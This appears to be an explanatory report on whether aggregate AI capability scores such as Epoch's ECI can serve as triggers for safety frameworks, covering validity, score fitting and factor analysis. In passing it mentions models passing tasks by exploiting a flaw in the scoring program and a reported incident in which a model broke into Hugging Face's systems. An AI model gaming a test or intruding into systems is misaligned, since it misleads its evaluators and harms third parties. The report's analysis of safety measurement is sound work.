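# Aggregate capability scores as triggers for AI safety measures

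## What a safety trigger needs from a capability score

An aggregate capability score is a single number that summarises how an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs on many different tests. These tests, together called the battery, usually cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Aggregate scores make it easy to compare models and track progress. A more capable model may also be better at helping someone do serious harm, so perhaps developers should have to take precautions when a model's score is high enough.

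Many developers already accept obligations of this general kind in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. The frameworks are built around what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

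### From a feared harm to an action

The reasoning behind an if-then commitment starts from a feared harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts the power to a city. Specialists work out which steps of the attack are hard for the people who might attempt it, and so which ability in a model, called a hazardous capability, would make the attack more likely. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of that ability at which its framework requires safeguards. It tests the model and acts if the results indicate that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development.

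A developer could tie its safety measures to something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but some small models may be dangerous and many large ones harmless. A direct limit on risk, like aviation's maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, requires accident data that nobody has for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. An aggregate score, like computing power, is convenient but only indirectly related to harm.

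Deciding which result on which test meets a threshold is hard because frameworks mostly state their thresholds in words, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy, in the version then under review, defined only one of its thresholds in quantitative terms, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would measure even that one. A trigger links the threshold to a test. It is an observable result that obliges someone to act, and if that result is a score, the cut-off is the value at which the trigger fires.

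### Why developers want an early, cheap signal

The obvious basis for a trigger is a specific test, meaning one or more tests aimed at one named capability. Some specific tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others are experiments in which researchers ask biology novices to work through a safe imitation of the steps in making a weapon, give only some of them access to the model, and compare the groups. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' practice, reports that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of the particular skills whose absence holds attackers back take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings call for more experts. Full simulations of a threat are "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model.

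Meanwhile, the model keeps changing. A large company may have many training runs under way. Some dangers arise before release, since a thief could steal a half-finished model, or the model could act in unexpected ways inside the company.

Specific tests also become saturated. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a slightly better model and a far better one get about the same score. For some hazards, there may be no test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a classification of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks (standardised tests for models) that found none covering evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

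General performance is an attractive early signal, and developers already use it as one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip closer assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, such as a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Some developers also track general benchmarks during training and investigate when a model departs sharply from the historical pattern. The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark gain will translate into real-world ability.

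### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difficulty. Model C is strong in cyber and weak in biology, and Model B is the reverse. Each model takes four tests, each marked out of 100, and its aggregate score is the unweighted average of the four.

| | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 70 |
| General reasoning | 70 | 70 |
| Cyber | 90 | 50 |
| Biology | 50 | 90 |
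| Aggregate score | 70 | 70 |

From the bottom row alone, a reader can correctly infer that both models do better on average on this battery than an older model that scored 45. A developer who knew nothing else could reasonably guess that both would do equally well in a subject outside the battery.

Suppose the developer's advisers consider a score of 80 or more on either the cyber or the biology test dangerous. Model C has reached that mark in cyber and Model B in biology, but their aggregate score of 70 shows neither result. A cut-off of 75 on the aggregate score would miss both models. A cut-off of 65 would catch both, but the developer still wouldn't know whether to prepare for hackers or for people trying to grow a pathogen. Averages over safety tests have the same limitation. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests,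 accepts that a composite can rank models on overall safety but argues that it cannot support claims about a single component, which safety decisions often depend on.

The pair is deliberately extreme. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, and how far real models depart from that pattern is an empirical question. The Frontier Model Forum takes such departures seriously enough to want domain experts to watch for models that perform similarly on general assessments while improving in a narrow area relevant to risk.

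### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have debated for most of a century what conclusions a test score supports, and their terms apply to AI models with little change.

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that is not measurement error:

reliability = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the observed scores)

*Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (American Educational Research Association and partner bodies, 2014) counts as error the random differences that appear when a test taker gets another set of similar tasks, or another qualified person marks the answers. Rewording the prompts can have a similar effect on an AI model's score. Suppose that repeated runs of Model C scatter around 70 with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 3 points, and that the scores of all models, old and new, have a standard deviation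 of 10. Reliability is then 1 − 3²/10², or 0.91. Among the newest models alone, the standard deviation of the scores might be only 4, and with the same error the battery's reliability would be 1 − 3²/4², or about 0.44. The second figure matters more for a trigger, because the models near the cut-off are mostly new ones with similar scores.

A highly reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Caban gives the example of raters who agree perfectly about how an AI agent handled simulated customers that do not behave like real ones. Their agreement shows only that they all saw the same unrealistic interactions.

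A construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of it. The classic statement, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), gives the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. To predict sweating, a researcher needs only that correlation and a description of how it was obtained. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If it does, a financial threat should produce a different result, and the researcher has to test this.

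Predictive validity, the simpler notion, is how accurately a score predicts an outcome that someone measures separately. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. The score may predict something the employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in blocks.

The two kinds of validity can conflict. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, explains that a test can be too narrow, leaving out important parts of the attribute it should measure, or too broad, letting other attributes influence the score. As a measure of cyber skill, the aggregate score in the table is too broad, since three-quarters of it comes from other subjects. A typical cyber test made of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model hunts for hidden text on a computer system, is too narrow, because real attacks involve more than that. Messick also notes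 that difficult wording spoils a test of subject knowledge but helps the test predict performance in a job that also demands good reading. A real cyberattack probably calls for planning and general problem-solving as well as knowledge of software flaws, so the reasoning results that make the aggregate score a worse measure of cyber skill might make it a better predictor of successful attacks.

Models like C and B can still occur even when an aggregate score predicts well across many models. If an aggregate score had a correlation of 0.9 with cyber results, models with the same aggregate score would still differ in their cyber results. Under the usual linear assumptions, the standard deviation of those results would be about 44 per cent (√(1 − 0.9²)) of the standard deviation across all models.

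### What the score means and whether to act on it

A claim that an aggregate score is valid must therefore specify which inference the score supports. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They give the example of a questionnaire that compares a student's interests with those of people in various occupations. Most students with high engineering scores were working as engineers 19 years later. This supports the engineering scale but adds only a little support for the art or management scales, although similar success with thirty scales would give real confidence in a thirty-first. Similarly, a good record of predicting cyber skill from an aggregate score is weak evidence that the score predicts biological skill.

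Messick extended the principle from inferences to actions, so both the meaning of a score and what people do because of it need support. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane turns this into a procedure in which the tester writes out every inference and assumption between the test responses and the eventual decision, then checks how plausible each one is. For Model B, the argument might run from "answered 70 per cent of these questions" to "is a highly capable model", then to "could help a novice make a weapon" and "needs biology safeguards". The first claim does little more than record the result, but the last two depend on evidence about biology that the aggregate score does not contain.

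The final step, assigning a safety level, deserves the same scrutiny. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treated an early version of Anthropic's framework as a measuring instrument that turns test results into a safety level. She asked whether the levels reflect the risk of catastrophe and whether different evaluators would assign the same level to the same model.

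Messick counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. For safety triggers, it is clearer to ask separately what the score means and whether acting on it leads to good decisions, because the answers can differ. The employer with the blocks may hire well without knowing what the test measures, while a perfect measure of cyber skill is useless as a trigger if the results arrive after the release. The second question also depends on facts outside the test, such as how bad a false alarm or a miss would be and what else the developer knows about the model.

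### Four things a trigger can start

A trigger can lead to further testing, closer monitoring, safeguards or a halt, and these do not all need equally good evidence. Caban applies a similar idea to agreement between raters, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect. He would accept 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.70 for scoring risks, but he wants 0.80 when a score decides whether a system may be deployed. The 0.70 and 0.80 thresholds are his own proposals, and they concern only how consistently raters score.

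Further testing requires the least from a capability score. A false alarm takes some days or weeks of work, while a miss may mean that a dangerous model is released without further examination. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately include too many models for this reason. A score of 70 would be reason enough to run full cyber and biology tests on both Model C and Model B. The developer would need only grounds for thinking that dangerous models are more common among high scorers, not a theory of what the score measures. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this kind of use even for tests that had not yet been validated, which they said could suggest ideas for other evidence to confirm but could not justify "terminal decisions".

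Closer monitoring is also easy to reverse, though the people doing it need some idea of what to look for. Some companies already monitor their models, so a trigger would increase monitoring rather than start it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments where the models use tools.

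The difference between Models B and C matters when the developer chooses safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions is a sensible precaution for Model B, but on Model C it would inconvenience honest biologists without reducing the cyber danger. The developer therefore needs a test for the particular hazard. Protection against theft is an exception. Both models need it because a stolen copy of either would be dangerous, so a general score is better evidence for this measure than for a filter.

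In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on a model on the basis of a preliminary assessment, although a halt to training or release is the most expensive response and would seem to require the strongest evidence. It was testing Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-defended targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was not a formal classification. OpenAI nevertheless continued its tests and planned to bring in outside evaluators, introduced comprehensive monitoring, tightened security around the model, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Later that month, after a separate incident in which another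 of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September.

OpenAI acted on evaluations of coding and cyber skill, so the episode is not a precedent for a halt based on an aggregate score. It does show that an inconclusive result can be enough for a partial halt that the developer can lift. Kasirzadeh suggests that at the higher safety levels, those who want to proceed should have to demonstrate safety first. Under that rule, a high aggregate score could justify a pause without proof of danger until the developer had a specific test that could settle the doubt.

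## How many test results become one number

Anyone who bases a trigger on an aggregate score has to choose how to calculate the score. One common method is to take a weighted average of the test results. Another is to fit a statistical model that estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. The choice matters most when AI models have taken different tests or some tests have become too easy.

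### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a weighted average of test results called the Intelligence Index. In version 4.3, tests of agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) had 30 per cent of the weight, coding 20 per cent, general tasks 30 per cent and scientific reasoning 20 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, Astra scored 59.1 per cent and Sol scored 39.9 per cent. That test has a weight of 10 per cent, so Astra's lead of 19.2 points adds 1.9 points to its index score. A large gain in one skill can therefore make little difference to the total.

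Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53, so it and Astra are a real but less extreme example of Models C and B. Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.1 did better on tests of scientific coding and office work. Artificial Analysis chose weights that suit a general comparison. Someone worried about cyberattacks could reasonably choose other weights and might then rank the two models differently.

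### A fitted scale

A weighted average works well if every model takes every test. The public record has many gaps, because nobody has run most old models on the newest tests and there is little point in running new models on tests they would find trivial. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which copes with these gaps. It rests on one equation:

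expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

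A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one two units above it 88 per cent. A steep slope usually means the questions are of similar difficulty, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

The equation closely resembles those of item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place test takers and questions on one scale. IRT normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but these are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues use an AI model's overall score on each benchmark. Their equation also assumes that one number can describe an AI model's capabilities, which they accept is a simplification.

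### Two models and three benchmarks

In this invented example, Model P is an older model with a capability of 1, and Model Q is a newer one with a capability of 2. Nobody has run Model Q on the easy benchmark.

| Benchmark | Slope | Difficulty | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 | 73% | not taken |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 12% | 50% |

Model Q's result on the medium benchmark, for instance, is σ(2 × (2 − 1)) = σ(2), or 88 per cent.

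A plain average handles the missing result badly. If it counts as zero, Model Q averages 46 per cent and Model P 45 per cent, so the two look almost equal. Averaging only the tests each model took gives Model Q 69 per cent, but a developer could then raise a model's average by leaving out the hard tests.

In practice, only the scores are known, so capability has to be calculated from them by working backwards. Suppose for now that the slopes and difficulties have already been estimated. Model Q's 88 per cent on the medium benchmark then implies a capability of 2, as does its 50 per cent on the hard one. Q's capability can therefore be estimated without the missing result, and the equation gives an expected score of 88 per cent for that benchmark.

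Real results rarely agree exactly. If Model Q had scored 40 per cent on the hard benchmark, that score alone would imply a capability of 1.80, while the medium benchmark would still imply 2. Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, which here gives a capability of about 1.84. This is closer to 1.80 than to 2 because expected scores change faster around 50 per cent than around 88 per cent, so the hard benchmark is more informative about a model at this level.

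### Linking old tests to new ones

The fitting program also has to estimate the slopes and difficulties, which requires benchmarks that several models have taken, so that their results are linked. The medium benchmark is one such link. If Model P had taken only the easy benchmark and Model Q only the hard one, the results would not show how far apart the two benchmarks or the two models were. With a chain of links, the program can compare two models that have no test in common.

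A reliable fit needs far more than five scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every test. They estimated 253 values from these scores, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for the public index, and Anthropic applies the same method with extra internal benchmarks to produce its own version, the AECI, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* by abstatisticalconsulting.

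The ECI has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Each benchmark supplies one score per model, however many questions it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers were the same. An index built from ten mathematics benchmarks and one cyber benchmark therefore depends much more on mathematics than on cyber.

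The scale also needs an anchor. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the differences between them unchanged, so all the expected scores would stay the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes wouldn't change the expected scores either. Ho and colleagues anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the original scale equals roughly 24 ECI points. Epoch could equally have chosen 0 and 1 for the two models, so their ECI scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

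ECI scores are easier to interpret alongside actual test results. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 that solved 8 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 solved 19 per cent.

### The frontier and its margin of error

Among models released by the end of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI, at 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, Claude Opus 5 had 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Counting from April 2024 gives about 15 points a year. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

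Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals five to six months of progress at 14 points a year, and it is several times wider than the gap between Fable 5 and the other three models. Intervals are narrower near GPT-5, whose score is exact by definition. GPT-5.1's runs from 148.6 to 150.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is estimated at 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so a developer with a cut-off of 155 could not be confident that the model was below it.

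Much of the uncertainty comes from missing benchmark results. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a similar scale to 64 benchmarks. The typical standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth, mainly because companies and testers run the leading models on more benchmarks.

When a test is so hard that nearly all models do badly, their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where even a large difference in capability hardly changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Scores were mostly low on Cybench, the only benchmark in their battery devoted to cyberattack skill, so it probably did little to separate most of the models.

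A fault in a linking benchmark is more serious, because it can distort the distance between old and new models. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones and could check nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years. Six showed such signs. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, since later models could have seen them in training, but other differences between models from different years could also explain it. Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with benchmarks whose results they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, or about 3 ECI points, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

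The estimated growth rate is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with randomly chosen subsets, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year (roughly 10 to 15 ECI points). Their main estimate was 0.55 units. But random subsets have much the same mix of subjects as the full battery, so we can't infer from these results how fast a score based mostly on biology tests would have risen.

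### Whether every point is the same size

Measuring growth in points per year also assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. A scale with equal steps is called an interval scale. Celsius is an example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race. Critics of the ECI argue that it can put models in approximately the right order without measuring the distances between them.

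Their argument starts from the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73 to 88 per cent. If the curve were a straight line, the first rise would count for about one and a half times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the curve), so the test results do not determine which spacing of capability scores is right.

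More generally, expected scores alone don't determine the distances between models. Someone could replace every capability C and difficulty D with e^C and e^D, which stretches the upper end of the scale, and then adjust the equation to take logarithms first. Every expected score would stay the same, but the distances between models would be very different. The distances are fixed by the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of one particular shape. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all do so.

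Even if equal steps on a scale represent equal gains in answering benchmark questions, they might not represent equal gains in capability. A language student who learns 1,000 words a year does not improve by the same amount each year, because the first thousand words make far more difference than the tenth thousand.

METR's time horizon may have the same problem, even though its unit is time. It is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Equal numbers of minutes may not represent equal gains in capability. METR has put the time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The upgrade looks more reasonable when counted as about 1.3 doublings,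 but then the logarithm determines the spacing of the scale.

Ho and colleagues found a formula that connects the two measures:

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

According to this formula, a rise in capability from 1.6 to 2.1 increases the time horizon from about 4 minutes to 24, and an equal rise to 2.6 increases it to 150 minutes. The steady rise of the ECI and the rapid growth of time horizons may therefore be the same progress measured on different scales.

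The critics also doubt the apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, and METR's time horizons began to grow faster at about the same time, which seems to support the finding. However, steady progress could look like an acceleration in either measure because of how its tests were combined. Many of the newer benchmarks in the ECI test multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at, and METR's measure combines a set of very short tasks with a set of much longer ones.

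Defenders of the ECI can reply that a different curve would probably change the details but not the broad trend. They can also ask what evidence would count against the criticism. For example, Epoch could refit the index with several different curves, or score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. If the acceleration disappeared, the critics would have strong evidence. If it survived, they could still reply that the same distortion affects every version, which is logically sound but makes the general criticism very hard to refute. The specific claim about 2024 deserves to be judged on such tests. Defenders add that the ECI draws on much more varied evidence than METR's mainly software-based tasks, so a quirk in one set of tasks should matter less. The drawback of this variety is that an ECI of 150 means little by itself, whereas "tasks that take an expert two hours"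 is easy to understand.

The mathematical part of the criticism is correct, and Zhu provides evidence that it can matter in practice. He used his scale to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between them, which cut the estimated rate of price decline from 59 to 32 per cent a year. When Zhu handled measurement error with the method he had chosen in advance, the change was smaller, from 40 to 29 per cent, and could have been due to chance.

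### Which triggers need equal points

A trigger with a fixed cut-off doesn't need each point to represent the same gain in capability across the scale. Suppose a developer must run full cyber tests on every model with an ECI above 155. If the scale is stretched, the cut-off moves with the models' scores, so the same models still require testing. The order of the scores is also enough to decide which of several models to test first, or whether a new model is more capable than one that has already passed.

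When a trigger depends on how far or how fast a score rises, it matters whether a point represents the same increase in ability anywhere on the scale. A rule that requires new safety tests after every 5-point rise treats the step from 160 to 165 as about as important as the step from 130 to 135. If the later step brings a much larger increase in dangerous ability, the developer will test too rarely as the models become more dangerous. Forecasts of when a model will reach a cut-off and claims that progress has doubled in speed also depend on points being equal.

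When a developer uses the score to predict an outcome such as success in simulated cyberattacks, the spacing of the scale matters only for some predictions. With results from many models near the cut-off, the developer can estimate the relationship between score and outcome directly, however the scale is spaced. To predict the outcome for models that score far above any yet tested, the developer has to assume a shape for that relationship, and that assumption depends on the spacing.

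### When the score changes and the model does not

Even a cut-off that depends only on how models rank requires a stable scale. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1 of its index. On version 4.3, the same model scored 51. Between the two versions, the company added harder tests and removed a science test that the best models had saturated. If a test has a weight of 5 per cent, replacing it with one on which a model scores 50 per cent instead of 95 lowers the model's average by 2.25 points, and several such changes add up.

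A safety rule with a cut-off of 60 would have applied to Claude Opus 5 in August but to no model on version 4.3, where the highest score was 53. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1. These revisions are sensible for an index meant to distinguish among the latest models, but a rule that uses the index has to specify a version or a way to convert the cut-off between versions.

The ECI handles new tests more smoothly because it estimates their difficulty, but its scores also change. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, GPT-5's estimated capability fell from 2.65 to 2.61, or about 1 ECI point.

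Results also depend on the scoring rules. On the business workflow test in version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent with partial credit for the objectives it met, but it completed only 41.6 per cent of the workflows in full. Under both rules, it received no credit for a workflow if it violated the test's safety rules. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but full completion may be more relevant to cyberattacks, where one failed step can stop the whole attack.

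The same model can also get different scores in different test set-ups. Ho and colleagues note that results often depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the computing power available while the model works, and the harness (or scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. They leave out results from harnesses built specially for one benchmark, and where a model has results from several set-ups, they keep the highest. Keeping the highest score is reasonable for a safety test, since an attacker would also look for the best set-up, but it skews comparisons between models in favour of those tested in more set-ups.

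Testers also have to decide how to score cheating. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but passed 12 of them by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Its score is 60 per cent if the testers accept those passes, 48 per cent if they count them as failures, and about 55 per cent if they discard the 12 tasks. The lowest figure is the fairest record of the work done, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The skill needed to exploit the scoring program may also be relevant to assessing danger.

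Finally, some benchmarks contain faulty questions, which can make a perfect score impossible. Suppose that a benchmark has a slope of 1 and that 5 per cent of its questions have the wrong answer in the marking key. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty will score 47.5 per cent instead of 50, and the equation will place it only 0.1 units too low. A model 4 units above the difficulty should score 98 per cent but will score about 93, which on this benchmark alone will place it almost 1.4 units too low. Results from harder benchmarks would correct part of this error, if the model had taken any. Faulty questions therefore most distort the scores of the strongest models, which are the ones most likely to be near a cut-off.

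## Whether the score measures one capability or several

A weighted average and a fitted scale both give one number per model, even if the measurements behind it are as unrelated as a model's chess results and the number of letters in its name. The usual evidence that an aggregate score is meaningful is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists developed factor analysis to study such patterns in people, and researchers now apply it to AI models.

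### What a first factor is

Suppose that many models take the four tests from the earlier example and that their results have these correlations:

| | Mathematics | General reasoning | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| General reasoning | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cyber | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1 |

An analyst tries to reproduce the table from a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors. With one factor, the equation for each test is:

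score = loading × factor + remainder

All scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the remainder is the part of the score specific to that test, including measurement error. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics and general reasoning and 0.8 for cyber and biology reproduce the whole table, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81 per cent for mathematics and 64 per cent for cyber.

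This factor could reflect a model's release date rather than general capability. Suppose that the four skills are entirely separate and that developers have improved all of them year by year. If mathematics and reasoning results each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date, cyber and biology results each have one of 0.8, and nothing else connects them, the table will be exactly the same.

A single factor can fit the results of several tests even if no skill is common to all of them. For example, five tests could draw on ten unrelated skills, with each test drawing equally on eight and no two tests leaving out the same skill. No skill would then be common to all five tests, but any two would share six of their eight skills, so their results would have a correlation of 0.75. A one-factor equation would fit these results perfectly, with a loading of 0.87 for every test.

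When all the correlations are positive, a large first factor is almost guaranteed. If every pair among *p* tests has the same correlation *r*, the best single combination of the tests (the first principal component, a close relative of the first factor) accounts for this share of the total variance:

(1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

The first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the five tests above. With twelve tests and a correlation of only 0.3, it still accounts for 36 per cent, about six times the share of any other component. Its size therefore mainly reflects how high the correlations are. High correlations are useful for prediction, but they don't show why the test scores are correlated.

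### The pattern in AI models

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. From the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, they settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model and the usual measure of its size.

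In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They first tried grouping the tests by abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the fit was not acceptable. In the version that did fit, a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and a second factor covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

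The newest model in the 2023 study came out in January of that year, but the pattern has persisted. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a separate study from his work on prices, analysed results from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

### Why the results rise and fall together

The simplest explanation for the correlated scores is a shared ability, perhaps general problem-solving, that helps a model on every test. Kearns suspects that much of this apparent ability reflects model size. He studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning questions. In a standard factor analysis of their scores, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance (the variance that tests share through the factors), and it correlated with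 parameter count. According to Zhu's account of the results, removing the estimated effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

A larger model may do better on many tests because its size gives it more ability, so size and ability need not be competing explanations. In Kearns's own statistical model, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence test results, with a separate error for each test. It fitted the data better than standard factor models and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that estimates capabilities without allowing for such errors.

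Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. He had results on all twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much effort it spends on a question. When he extracted three factors, the first carried 74.5 per cent of the common variance, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² of 0.505). When he removed each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent.

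That fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval running from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The share itself also depends on the method. It was 90.2 per cent when Zhu kept one configuration per model and 94.5 per cent when he used ranks instead of scores. Removing the trend also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to improve them. If a shared ability had grown steadily over the period, this adjustment would remove much of it.

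Overlapping test content could also produce the correlations, as in the example of the ten skills. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, using more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard that Kearns studied. Some pairs of questions remained related even after the researchers allowed for a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. When they reassigned questions to benchmarks at random, their more flexible statistical models still fitted well. Differently named benchmarks may therefore test some of the same things, or share quirks of format and marking.

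Finally, developers may be training for the same targets. If every company works on mathematics, programming and office tasks before each release, results in all three will rise together, even if the training for each is separate. Hardy and colleagues found that about 9 per cent of the variation in scores was associated with who submitted the model, compared with 4 per cent for its architecture. They think the submitter's share reflects differences in training data, computing power and methods.

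Training can also move results on different benchmarks in opposite directions. Models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of flexible, informal reasoning. The MuSR estimate was much less stable.

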